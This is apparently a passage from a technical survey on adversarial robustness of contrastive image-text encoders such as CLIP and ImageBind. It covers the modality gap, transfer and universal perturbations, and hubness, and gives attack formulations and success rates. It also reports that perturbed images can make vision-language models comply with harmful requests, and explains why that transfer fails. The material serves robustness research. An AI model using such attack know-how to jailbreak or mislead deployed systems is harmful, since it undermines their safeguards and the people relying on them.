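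A large drop in the distance between centres can also overstate how much has changed. In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) froze two existing encoders, one for images and text and one for sound and text, and trained a small layer on top of each. The layer outputs a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, instead of a point on the sphere. This reduced the distance between centres by 97% to 99%, but all distances tend to be smaller in such a space. With a linear layer on MS-COCO, the distance between centres was 97% smaller than with the same layer on the sphere, but only 35% smaller relative to the spread within each set. Image-to-text search was somewhat worse, with a ranking score of 0.593 instead of 0.644.

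## Whether that arrangement makes the encoder easier to attack

How small a perturbation can change an image's label depends on how far the image's embedding is from the nearest boundary between labels, and on how strongly the embedding responds to the pixels. Suppose the distance to the boundary is $m$, and no perturbation moves the embedding by more than $L$ times the perturbation's own length. Any perturbation that changes the label must then be at least this long:

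$$\frac{m}{L}$$

The arrangement of embeddings on the sphere determines $m$ but not $L$, which depends on the encoder's layers. Researchers have still linked the arrangement to attacks. Some argue that contrastive training spreads images so evenly that classes are poorly separated. Others attribute fragile decisions to the modality gap, or find that an attack works better when the attacked embedding stays on the image side of the gap.

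### Images that spread too evenly

Contrastive encoders that learn from images alone, such as SimCLR, treat two altered versions of one photograph as a match and every other photograph in the batch as a mismatch. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, argue that this makes them easier to attack than supervised networks. Their argument has three premises:

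1. Some of the mismatches are false negatives, which show the same kind of thing as the original photograph. The loss pushes these apart too, so individual images spread evenly over the sphere.
2. When individual images spread evenly, classes are poorly separated. Images of one class are almost as far from each other as from images of other classes.
3. Poor separation leaves images close to the boundaries between classes, where a small perturbation can push them across.

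To test this, they trained ResNet-50 networks in three ways: with cross-entropy loss on labels, with contrastive learning without labels, and with supervised contrastive learning, which treats all images of a class as matches. Each network trained for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same image alterations. They then attacked the networks using AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255 and averaged the results over five runs.

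| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Contrastive without labels | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the argument. With supervised contrastive learning, images of different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images of the same class. Without labels, the ratio was only 1.19. On CIFAR-100, the encoder trained without labels again did worst, but supervised contrastive learning fell behind ordinary supervised learning. We can't tell from the two ratios whether class separation explains this reversal, because they are for the contrastive encoders on CIFAR-10.

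These differences are in how quickly the networks' accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of both the ordinary supervised network and the one trained without labels to 0.0%.

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, reached a similar result with projected gradient descent on the same two datasets. Contrastive learning without labels was the least robust method, and adding a loss that used labels made it more robust. But when they trained first the encoder and then the whole classifier on attacked images, the network that had started with contrastive learning did best, so the contrastive loss does not make the weakness permanent.

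The best evidence about cause comes from an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues changed only how training handled false negatives. They stopped treating two images as a mismatch if their embeddings were already very similar, and they relaxed this threshold as the encoder improved. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half the gap with supervised contrastive learning. Two earlier filters, designed by other researchers to improve clean accuracy, raised accuracy under attack only to 14.7% and 15.1%. False negatives therefore seem to cause part of the weakness in these encoders. Gupta and colleagues expected the filter to work by tightening the classes, but the rise in accuracy doesn't confirm that it did.

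### Contrastive encoders that resist better than supervised ones

If false negatives were the main cause, encoders trained without mismatched pairs should be harder to attack. BYOL and DINO use no such pairs and instead train a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. SwAV does not use them either, but its training distributes images evenly among clusters, so it too should spread embeddings evenly.

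Gupta and colleagues tested published versions of these encoders on ImageNet with AutoAttack at a budget of only 0.25/255. Among the ResNet-50 versions, BYOL kept 17.3% accuracy and the supervised network 16.2%, compared with 10.8% for SwAV and 4.4% for SimCLR. Among Vision Transformers, DINO kept 51.5%, the supervised network 47.0% and MoCoV3, a contrastive encoder, 27.9%. This order matches the argument's prediction. But under projected gradient descent at a larger budget of 1/255, DINO kept 14.1%, about half as much as the supervised network.

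*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tested more encoders in their ResNet-50 form and reached a different conclusion. The table compares ImageNet accuracy at 0.25/255 in the two sets of experiments. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the 40-step attack is projected gradient descent.

| ResNet-50 encoder | Trains on mismatched pairs | Gupta and colleagues: one step | Gupta and colleagues: 40 steps | Çağatan and colleagues: one step | Çağatan and colleagues: 40 steps |
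|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | no | 38.2% | 28.2% | 38.8% | 35.4% |
| SimCLR | yes | 24.3% | 10.9% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| MoCoV3 | yes | – | – | 42.7% | 42.6% |
| SwAV | no, but spreads images evenly | 23.4% | 11.7% | 24.7% | 26.7% |
| BYOL | no | 39.4% | 32.6% | 39.4% | 39.8% |
| DINO | no | – | – | 24.7% | 25.9% |

MoCoV3 trains on mismatched pairs with the same type of loss as SimCLR, yet it was more robust than the supervised network. DINO uses no mismatched pairs and was about as vulnerable as SimCLR. The ranking also depends on the architecture. Gupta and colleagues compared DINO and MoCoV3 only as Vision Transformers, and found DINO more robust.

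The 40-step attack used by Çağatan and colleagues was probably not running at full strength. It should have done more damage than their one-step attack, but it did slightly less against four of the six encoders. The one-step results do not have this problem, agree closely with the earlier ones, and also put MoCoV3 ahead of the supervised network. The comparison also covers only a narrow range of perturbation budgets, because at 1/255 the 40-step attack reduced every encoder's accuracy to 1.2% or less.

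Successive versions of MoCo use the same type of loss but differ in robustness. Averaged over many kinds of attack, the first version lost 71% of its clean accuracy, the second 52% and the third 46%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to small extra networks that the later versions add on top of the encoder during training. This explanation is plausible, but the versions also differ in other ways, including batch size, so the comparison is not controlled.

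Çağatan and colleagues also checked the third premise more directly by measuring distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 for their encoders. They found no meaningful correlation between these distances and robustness. This is less surprising given $L$, because an encoder whose classes are far apart is still easy to attack if its embeddings move a long way when the pixels change. Chung and Kim's objection that the usual contrastive losses shape the distribution of embeddings but not their response to pixels applies here too.

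### How far the argument extends to CLIP

CLIP learns to match images with captions. Two photographs of tennis matches are likely to have similar captions, so training pulls both towards the same area of the text embeddings. This partly offsets the effect of false negatives, which push similar images apart and are still common in CLIP's large batches.

CLIP's image embeddings are also far from evenly spread, because the cone effect crowds them together. CLIP is still very easy to attack, so an encoder can be vulnerable without an even spread. The cone effect doesn't guarantee well-separated classes either. A direction shared by all the embeddings brings images closer together both within and between classes, so the ratio between the two distances doesn't necessarily improve.

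Tight classes would also limit the distinctions CLIP can make. According to *Perfectly Balanced* (2022), supervised contrastive learning collapses each class to a single point on the training data, and the encoder then transfers poorly from broad classes to finer ones. An encoder that maps every dog to one point cannot tell a terrier from a spaniel. CLIP has to match images with almost any description, so it has no single list of classes that training could safely collapse.

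Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of CLIP with supervised networks in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. They attacked zero-shot CLIP and ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they used DeepFool to search for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. The table gives the median size of these perturbations, measured as the largest change to any pixel value.

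| Architecture | CLIP: clean accuracy | Supervised: clean accuracy | CLIP: median perturbation | Supervised: median perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 76.1% | 0.05/255 | 0.5/255 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.3% | 76.2% | 0.08/255 | 0.6/255 |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 78.7% | 0.2/255 | 1.2/255 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.9% | 84.2% | 0.2/255 | 1.0/255 |

Fooling the supervised networks took perturbations four to ten times as large as those that fooled CLIP. Attacks that used only the models' outputs found a similar or larger difference, so the result does not depend on how well gradient-based attacks work on CLIP. Wang and colleagues also replaced CLIP's handwritten prompts with automatically learned ones, which hardly changed the figures, so the wording of the labels is unlikely to be the main problem.

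This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. The supervised networks trained on ImageNet and learned a classifier for these thousand classes, while CLIP trained on web images and used text embeddings as its classifier. CLIP was also less accurate before any attack. An image that a model already misclassifies needs no perturbation, so counting such images would lower CLIP's median more than the supervised networks'.

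CLIP also did badly in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), which tested ways of recognising whether a picture comes from an unfamiliar set of classes. CIFAR-100 was the familiar set and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one. The score was the probability of ranking a random pair of pictures correctly, so guessing gives 50%. Perturbations of 1/255 lowered CLIP's score from 94.7% to under 10%, the worst result of any method tested.

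A much larger comparison seems to point the other way, but it used different kinds of attack, so its results do not conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, a successor to DINO. The attacks were visible changes such as geometric patterns laid over the picture, blur, noise and changes of artistic style. None followed a gradient or kept within a small budget. They succeeded on average 27.9% of the time against contrastive models, 28.4% against self-supervised ones and 34.3% against supervised ones.

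Zimmerli and colleagues found that the type of training mattered less than model size and data quality. Attack success fell by 13.4 percentage points with a tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 points with a tenfold increase in data. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. The largest SigLIP models nearly matched it, but were trained on about 155 times as much data. Most CLIP models were easier to attack than expected from the amount of their training data.

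DINOv2 also resisted small perturbations well in *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), which tested detectors of AI-generated pictures built on CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised Vision Transformer. Even with full access to the DINOv2 detector, projected gradient descent succeeded at most 62% of the time. *Backbone is All You Need* attributes this to DINOv2's training, which makes it represent the structure of objects, while CLIP's training prioritizes matching images with language. That explanation is untested, and detecting generated pictures is a narrow task. Testing whether even spread matters in CLIP would require varying the spread while keeping the data, architecture and classifier the same.

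### Why a wide gap makes decisions sensitive to noise

Chowers and colleagues study a different kind of robustness. They add random noise to one set of embeddings and define robustness as the probability that an item in the other set keeps the same nearest neighbour. In zero-shot classification, this is the probability that an image keeps its label when the label embeddings shift slightly.

A two-dimensional example shows why the modality gap matters to how easily the encoder can be attacked. Two label embeddings are at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and an image embedding is at $(0.3,h)$. The gap runs vertically, so $h$ is the image's distance from the texts across the gap. The boundary between the labels is the vertical axis, and the image is to the right of it, so the image gets the label at $(1,0)$ whatever the value of $h$.

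Now suppose that noise moves the two labels in opposite directions, so that the boundary turns about the origin. The image changes its label once the boundary has turned through the angle

$$\arctan\frac{0.3}{h}$$

This is 8.5 degrees for an image at $h=2$ and 31 degrees for one at $h=0.5$. A given tilt covers more distance further from the origin, so it reaches the distant image first.

The proof expresses this with dot products. Let $w$ be the difference between the two labels, $y$ the image and $\eta$ the noise in the difference. The image keeps its label if

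$$w^{\top}y+\eta^{\top}y>0$$

The first term is 0.6 at any height. The second is random, with standard deviation $s\|y\|$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and $\|y\|$ is the distance from the origin to the image. Closing the gap shortens $y$, which reduces the second term's standard deviation but not the first term. With Gaussian noise and $s=0.7$, the image keeps its label 66% of the time at $h=2$ and 93% of the time at $h=0.5$.

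Theorem 3.4 generalises this. It assumes that the gap vector is perpendicular to the differences within each set, and that the noise is equally strong in every direction and averages zero across the labels. Under these assumptions, moving an image across the gap towards the texts always makes its label more stable. Without noise, shifting a whole set across the gap doesn't change any nearest neighbour (Theorem 3.5).

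The result depends on the assumption about noise. If the noise also shifts the midpoint between the labels, the result still holds as long as the image's distance from the boundary is greater than the size of that shift. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the best direction in which to move the embeddings may not be along the gap.

### Tests with noise, rounding and new wording

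Chowers and colleagues tested the prediction on several published encoders, using zero-shot classification and multiple-choice questions about pictures. They added Gaussian noise to the text embeddings 100 times for each gap size. The narrower the gap, the more answers stayed the same. Other kinds of noise gave the same pattern, provided the noise was independent across coordinates and averaged zero.

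Quantisation is a practical source of such errors. It rounds each number in an embedding to one of a few levels, which saves storage when a search engine keeps millions of embeddings. Closing the gap before rounding made the nearest neighbours considerably more stable. Choosing the shift that minimised the gap between the rounded embeddings worked best, because rounding errors do not always average to zero.

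Rewording the text breaks the theorem's assumptions. Chowers and colleagues compared 400 ways of phrasing the ImageNet labels, such as "an image of a" in place of "a photo of a". The resulting shifts in the embeddings were strongly correlated between coordinates, did not average to zero, and lay almost entirely within the space that the texts already occupy. They also altered the picture questions, replacing each correct answer with another acceptable one and drawing new wrong answers at random. Models with a narrower gap still answered more of these altered questions correctly, and their accuracy on the original questions stayed the same. The theorem does not explain this improvement, so its cause is unclear.

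The correction removes only the part of the gap vector that is exactly perpendicular to the text embeddings. In real encoders this part can be much shorter than the whole vector, in which case removing it closes little of the gap and adds little stability. Chowers and colleagues offer a second version that closes more of the gap but loses some accuracy.

### Why these results do not cover pixel attacks

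None of these experiments changes a pixel. A pixel attack has a different geometry because it moves the image embedding and leaves the label embeddings in place. In the drawing, the image embedding must move 0.3 to the left to cross the boundary at both $h=2$ and $h=0.5$, so closing the gap does not increase this distance.

Theorem 3.5 leads to the stronger conclusion that a shift that leaves the nearest label of every image unchanged also leaves robust accuracy unchanged. Those images include every attacked image, so exactly the same perturbations fool the classifier before and after the shift. The correction protects against errors in the text embeddings but gives zero-shot classification no protection against perturbed pixels. The less exact version changes some answers, but the theorems give no reason to expect those changes to make attacks harder.

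Random noise also differs from an attack in that it spreads across all directions in the embedding space. In one test, Chowers and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 in each coordinate. In 512 dimensions, this noise has a length of about 0.57 but moves an embedding by only about 0.025 in any particular direction. Zhang, Jha and colleagues' attack on ImageBind at 1/255 moved embeddings an average of 0.48 toward the target, about 19 times as far as the noise typically would.

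Adding noise to the embeddings also bypasses the encoder, so it tests how much error the final comparison can tolerate, which corresponds to $m$, but not how far a given change in pixels moves the embedding, which corresponds to $L$. An encoder could tolerate a lot of embedding noise and still be easy to attack because small changes in pixels move its embeddings far.

An encoder trained to have a smaller gap is a separate case, because the training may also change how it responds to pixels. Attacking both this encoder and an ordinary one with the same architecture and training data would show whether the size of the gap is related to how easy an encoder is to attack, but a difference could come from the change in training rather than the gap itself.

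### Keeping the attacked embedding on the image side

For some downstream systems, the success of a pixel attack depends on where the attacked embedding lies relative to the gap. Sawai and Zhou compared attacks whose embeddings had about the same similarity to the target but differed in their position along the gap vector.

Let $z$ be the embedding of the attacked image, $t$ the embedding of the target text and $\hat g$ the gap vector from images to texts, scaled to length 1. Their attack, GapAttack, maximises

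$$z^{\top}t+\lambda\,(t-z)^{\top}\hat g$$

The first term is the target similarity. The second rewards embeddings that stay on the image side, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because $t$ does not change during the attack, the whole expression differs only by a constant from

$$z^{\top}(t-\lambda\hat g)$$

GapAttack is therefore an ordinary targeted embedding attack whose target is the text embedding moved part of the way towards the images. Sawai and Zhou chose $\lambda$ so that the attacked images would, on average, lie as far along the gap as unaltered photographs.

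Researchers altered 350 ImageNet photographs to attack CLIP ViT-B/32, each with a randomly chosen class as its target. They then passed the embeddings to two captioning systems, one trained on MS-COCO and the other on Conceptual Captions, a larger set of web images. They counted an attack on captioning as successful if the target was among the ten classes, out of a thousand, whose labels were closest in meaning to the caption. Unaltered photographs met this test by chance about 2% of the time.

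| Position of the attacked embedding | Zero-shot classification | Captions, MS-COCO system | Captions, Conceptual Captions system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not controlled | 100.0% | 44.0% | 55.7% |
| Image side of the gap | 100.0% | 57.4% | 64.9% |
| Pushed in a random direction | 99.7% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Text side of the gap | – | 36.0% | 38.6% |

Pushing the embedding in a random direction made captioning attacks less successful, so the improvement depends on pushing along the gap, not just on adding a second term. A stronger push towards the images gave a lower peak than the calibrated one, which suggests that captioning attacks also become less effective when the embedding moves too far along the gap.

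The experiment used a budget of 32/255, eight times the level at which Schlarmann and colleagues think an attentive viewer might notice a change. Sawai and Zhou also stopped each attack at several levels of target similarity. After seeing the captions, they chose the best level to report for each row and system, so the table compares the methods' best results rather than their performance at one fixed similarity.

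The tests on ImageBind did hold target similarity fixed. They used 100 photographs, a captioning system and the image generator BindDiffusion. "Ordinary" means the attack did not control the position along the gap.

| Target similarity | Captions: ordinary | Captions: image side | Generated pictures: ordinary | Generated pictures: image side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 24% | 24% | 30% |
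| 0.4 | 38% | 47% | 57% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 49% | 69% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 51% | 80% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 56% | 81% | 90% |

Each percentage point represents one photograph, so the smallest differences mean little on their own, but the image side did better in all ten comparisons. It also removed the drop in captioning success between similarities of 0.6 and 0.7, which suggests that the ordinary attack had been moving embeddings into a part of the sphere that the captioner handles less well.

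Sawai and Zhou used the attacked image to search a collection of 1,000 photographs, one from each class, and checked whether the photograph of the target class ranked first. Staying on the image side raised the success rate at three of nine similarity levels, made no difference at one and lowered it at five. At a similarity of 0.7, the rate fell from 62% to 53%. At 0.9, it fell from 57% to 2%, partly because few attacks reached that similarity while staying on the image side. Neither similarity to the target text nor position along the gap fully determines how the target photograph ranks against the others.

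The captioners' training on image embeddings rather than text embeddings could explain Dou and colleagues' success with pictures as targets, but it cannot be the whole explanation for the captioning results. Sawai and Zhou also tested a captioner trained on text embeddings, for which attacks from the text side should have worked better. Those attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 72.0% from the image side, although these figures too are the best results at separately chosen similarity levels.

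Each comparison used the same encoder, photographs and downstream system throughout, so the experiments are good evidence that an embedding's position affects what captioners and image generators produce. But they give no evidence that the gap makes CLIP easier to attack. The ordinary attack already changed the zero-shot label every time. In captioning, the gap seems to have hindered attacks, because aiming straight at a text drew the embedding away from the image side, where attacks worked better. An attacker can avoid much of this problem by shifting the target or using a picture as the target. In four captioning tests, GapAttack beat the best of three earlier attacks, one of which aims at pictures, by 1.0 to 9.2 percentage points.

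## Perturbations that work on other encoders, other images and many queries

The attacks described so far fit one perturbation to one image and one target, usually with the gradients of the encoder under attack. Other perturbations may fool an encoder that the attacker never had access to, work on almost any image, or bring one image close to thousands of different queries. An attack can have one of these properties without the others.

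### Transfer between encoders

An attack transfers if a perturbation computed on a surrogate model also fools a different model. Two encoders' embedding spaces usually have unrelated coordinates, so an attacker can reuse the perturbed image on a second encoder but not its embedding from the first. A targeted embedding attack transfers if the second encoder places the perturbed image close to its own embedding of the target.

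Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested this on four encoders with a budget of 16/255. ImageBind and one model from OpenCLIP, an open-source family of CLIP encoders, are Vision Transformers, while AudioCLIP and a second OpenCLIP model are ResNets. The table gives the share of perturbed images that received the target label in zero-shot classification.

| Surrogate | ImageBind | OpenCLIP transformer | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet |
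|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP transformer | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models together | 100% | 100%* | 90% | 100%* |

*This encoder was also one of the surrogates.

Perturbations transferred well within each architecture but almost never between architectures. The last row shows that one perturbation can steer two very different encoders at once. However, ImageBind and AudioCLIP were each closely related to a surrogate, so the result does not show that such a perturbation would work on a third, unrelated encoder.

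ImageBind may be nearly identical to its relative, OpenCLIP's transformer. It keeps that model's core image encoder, according to *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024). In image search, the two rank the correct picture first for 48.4% and 48.5% of captions. For AudioCLIP, the table uses a partly trained checkpoint that is probably still close to the ResNet version of CLIP it started from. Perturbations did not transfer to the fully trained AudioCLIP.

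On Titan, Amazon's proprietary embedding model, 3% of the perturbations made on surrogate models worked directly. After Zhang, Jha and colleagues refined the perturbations by querying Titan, 42% worked.

### Why some perturbations transfer

Two encoders can share weights, architecture, training data or learned features, and related encoders usually share several of these. Separating their effects on transfer requires comparing models that differ in only one of them.

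Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, start from a case in which transfer must succeed. One network turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and gives the output $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network uses the internal vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. Their outputs are always equal:

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

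Any change to the pixels therefore affects both networks equally. A change that the attacker adds directly to the internal vector does not. If $Q$ is a random rotation and the vector has $H$ entries, the strongest such change has an average effect on the second network of only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

times its effect on the first. This is 3.5% for 512 entries, and the effect is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

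By the same reasoning, a pixel attack would transfer perfectly between two CLIP models whose embedding spaces differed only by a rotation, because the text embeddings would rotate along with the image embeddings. So different coordinates alone cannot explain why attacks fail to transfer between transformers and ResNets, and the encoders must respond differently to the perturbed pixels.

#### Weights, architecture and data

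Adversarial perturbations can transfer between networks with different weights. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Pixel perturbations made on some of the classifiers worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Perturbations of internal vectors mostly failed to transfer.

Shared weights do help an attack transfer when it targets internal vectors. The same team fine-tuned one language model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. The internal vectors of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on these vectors transferred consistently between the 13 versions but rarely between independent models.

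The most systematic comparison uses deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They attacked each one at 8/255 and tried the perturbed images on all the others. One attack was a version of AutoAttack, and the other applied small random rotations, shifts and noise while it optimised the perturbation. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the attacked and tested detectors shared each property, with the other properties held fixed.

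| Shared property | AutoAttack | Attack with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Architecture family only (convolutional or transformer) | +3.7 | +7.1 |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |

All four properties helped under both attacks, but their ranking changed. What makes perturbations transfer may therefore depend on the attack, because different attacks exploit different similarities.

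Shared starting weights could explain only part of the effect of pretraining. In 750 of the 870 matched comparisons, the two detectors have different architectures, so they cannot share weights. Even if pretraining made a difference of 100 points in each of the other 120 comparisons, they would account for only 14 of the 21 points under the second attack.

These detectors are not contrastive encoders, and Mamede and colleagues trained each combination of architecture and data only once. Training a similar set of CLIP models, with several random seeds for each combination, would show whether the same causes operate in CLIP.

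#### Learned features

If different networks learn the same non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues' explanation suggests, a perturbation that adds those features should fool all of them. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this in *X-Transfer Attacks*, where they tested published perturbations on nine CLIP encoders. One perturbation, made by other researchers for an ordinary image classifier called GoogLeNet, reduced the encoders' zero-shot accuracy by an average of 42%. GoogLeNet shares neither weights nor a contrastive loss with CLIP, so very different networks have some weaknesses in common. But this perturbation only had to cause errors, whereas Zhang, Jha and colleagues' targeted attacks almost never transferred between architectures.

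Encoders can also share an architecture and starting weights but have different weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about pictures, some using ordinary CLIP and others using adversarially fine-tuned versions of it. Untargeted perturbations of 4/255 made on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on the systems with fine-tuned encoders, but perturbations made on one fine-tuned encoder had more effect on systems that used the others. The first result is partly expected, because the fine-tuned encoders resist small perturbations in general. The second suggests that similar training leaves them sensitive to similar patterns.

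### When transfer fails

Perturbed images that make one vision-language model comply with harmful requests rarely work on another. Two groups, Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al., found this independently in 2024. Transfer failed even for images optimised on eight models at once. In these systems, an adapter converts the image encoder's output into input for the language model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the converted vectors were dissimilar in every pair of models they compared. When they skipped the image encoder and adapter and optimised the converted vectors directly, the attacks transferred, so the adapter seems to have been the obstacle in these experiments.

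Attacks made on an image encoder alone can also transfer poorly to vision-language models, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). The paper attributes this to models relying on different parts of a picture. The regions that match a caption's words are more consistent across models, but existing attacks do not disrupt them enough.

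A failed transfer is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a perturbation made with another surrogate might have worked. With a single surrogate, Mamede and colleagues' two attacks succeeded on average only 7.2% and 19.5% of the time. But 64.5% of images were vulnerable to at least one perturbation in their collection, even after they excluded surrogates that had the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. This is an upper limit on the success rate for that collection, because an attacker would have to know which perturbation to choose for each image to reach it.

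### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that works on most images. To find one, an attacker optimises the average result over a large set of pictures. With $f$ as the image encoder and $\delta$ as the perturbation, the untargeted version is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

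The untargeted version pushes each picture's embedding away from its original position. The targeted version maximises the pictures' average similarity to one target text. In both cases, the pattern cannot depend on the details of any one picture, so it must exploit something general about how the encoder treats pictures.

X-Transfer, a method by Huang and colleagues, searches for a universal perturbation that also transfers between encoders. It draws on a pool of 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP encoders and uses only a few of them at each step to reduce computation. It favours encoders that the current perturbation fools least, but also selects ones it has seldom used.

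They tested the resulting perturbations on nine CLIP encoders and four vision-language models outside the pool, with a budget of 12/255. They measured success as the share of its original performance that a model loses, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 15% counts as 75%. The table shows this loss for different numbers of surrogates. The classification column averages eight datasets, and the caption columns are for MS-COCO.

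| Surrogates in the pool | Classification | Finding a picture's caption | Finding a caption's picture | LLaVA captions | BLIP-2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 42.3% | 34.5% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 63.7% | 58.8% | 21.0% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 70.1% | 65.7% | 24.2% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 71.8% | 65.8% | 29.6% | 64.1% |

The best earlier method reduced the nine encoders' classification accuracy by 51.6% on average. AdvCLIP, an older perturbation, reduced it by only about 3%, which means many universal perturbations for CLIP do not transfer. Losses in captioning and question answering also varied widely between downstream systems. With 64 surrogates, they ranged from 4% for MiniGPT-4 to 67% for BLIP-2 on the same dataset.

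Huang and colleagues' comparison suggests that the pool of encoders matters more than the selection rule, which they credit for most of the method's success. With 16 encoders, choosing at random at each step gave 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the full rule and 48.4% for a single surrogate. Variety in the pool may matter more than size, since adding surrogates did not seem to improve transfer in Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment with ten networks of identical architecture. The nine test encoders were outside Huang and colleagues' pool but may still have been related to it, because public CLIP models often share architectures and training data.

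Perturbations made on Vision Transformers could fool ResNets, but those made on ResNets did poorly against Vision Transformers. Zhang, Jha and colleagues found almost no transfer in either direction, probably because their perturbations had to reach a chosen target, which is harder than causing any error.

Many of the perturbations look like buildings mixed with nonsensical lettering, and these shapes become clearer as the pool grows and the attack improves. CLIP encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures produced perturbations that look like such pictures, while changing the images used to compute the perturbation made little difference to transfer. Both findings suggest that universal perturbations reflect what the encoders learned from their training data. But a pattern's appearance to people does not always predict how CLIP encodes it, since CLIP matched some of the building-like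 patterns with unrelated concepts such as cheese.

#### Attacking the relations between embeddings

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, attribute poor transfer to the loss that the attacker optimises. Earlier losses, in their view, treat images and texts symmetrically or compare whole distributions, and so ignore how individual embeddings relate to one another. Their method, ARG-Attack, combines three terms:

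- a cosine term that makes the image embeddings drift in a consistent direction;
- a term that draws the attacked embeddings towards a shared centre;
- a term that disrupts the matching between images and their texts.

The second and third terms act on the arrangement of embeddings, which is left out of attacks that treat each image separately. Ye and colleagues report that ARG-Attack is competitive with earlier methods when the attacker has full access, and clearly better when the perturbation has to transfer.

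The loss also seems to matter. In X-Transfer, when Huang and colleagues replaced their simple cosine loss with one from an earlier attack on CLIP, the perturbations transferred less well, even though the surrogates were chosen in the same way. Both the loss and the choice of surrogates therefore affect transfer, and comparing two complete methods cannot separate their effects. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, focus on a third factor, the optimisation process, and refine the perturbation at both the sample level and the optimisation-step level.

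### One image for many queries

In a search engine, a hub is an item that comes up for unusually many queries. To find hubs, researchers count how often each item $x$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of a query:

$$N_k(x)=\big|\{q\in\mathcal{Q} : x \text{ is among the } k \text{ items nearest to } q\}\big|$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of queries. With 25,000 queries and 5,000 pictures, $N_1$ averages 5, and a picture that comes first for 100 queries is a hub. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counts the 15 nearest images to each text query in CLIP, and *Balance Act* (2023) measures how lopsided the distribution of counts is. Not every hub is an error, because some pictures really do fit many queries.

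Hubs arise in high dimensions because a small general advantage can outweigh the differences between queries. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the query embeddings. The similarity between a query $q$ and an item $x$ is then

$$q\cdot x=\mu\cdot x+(q-\mu)\cdot x$$

The first term is the same for every query, so an item close to the mean has an advantage on all of them. The second term depends on the query. If queries vary equally in $d$ directions, its typical size is at most about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.04 in 512. An advantage of 0.1 would hardly matter in three dimensions, but in 512 it can decide most rankings. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, which weakens this effect but does not remove it. The cone effect strengthens it, because texts whose embeddings point in similar directions have a long mean vector.

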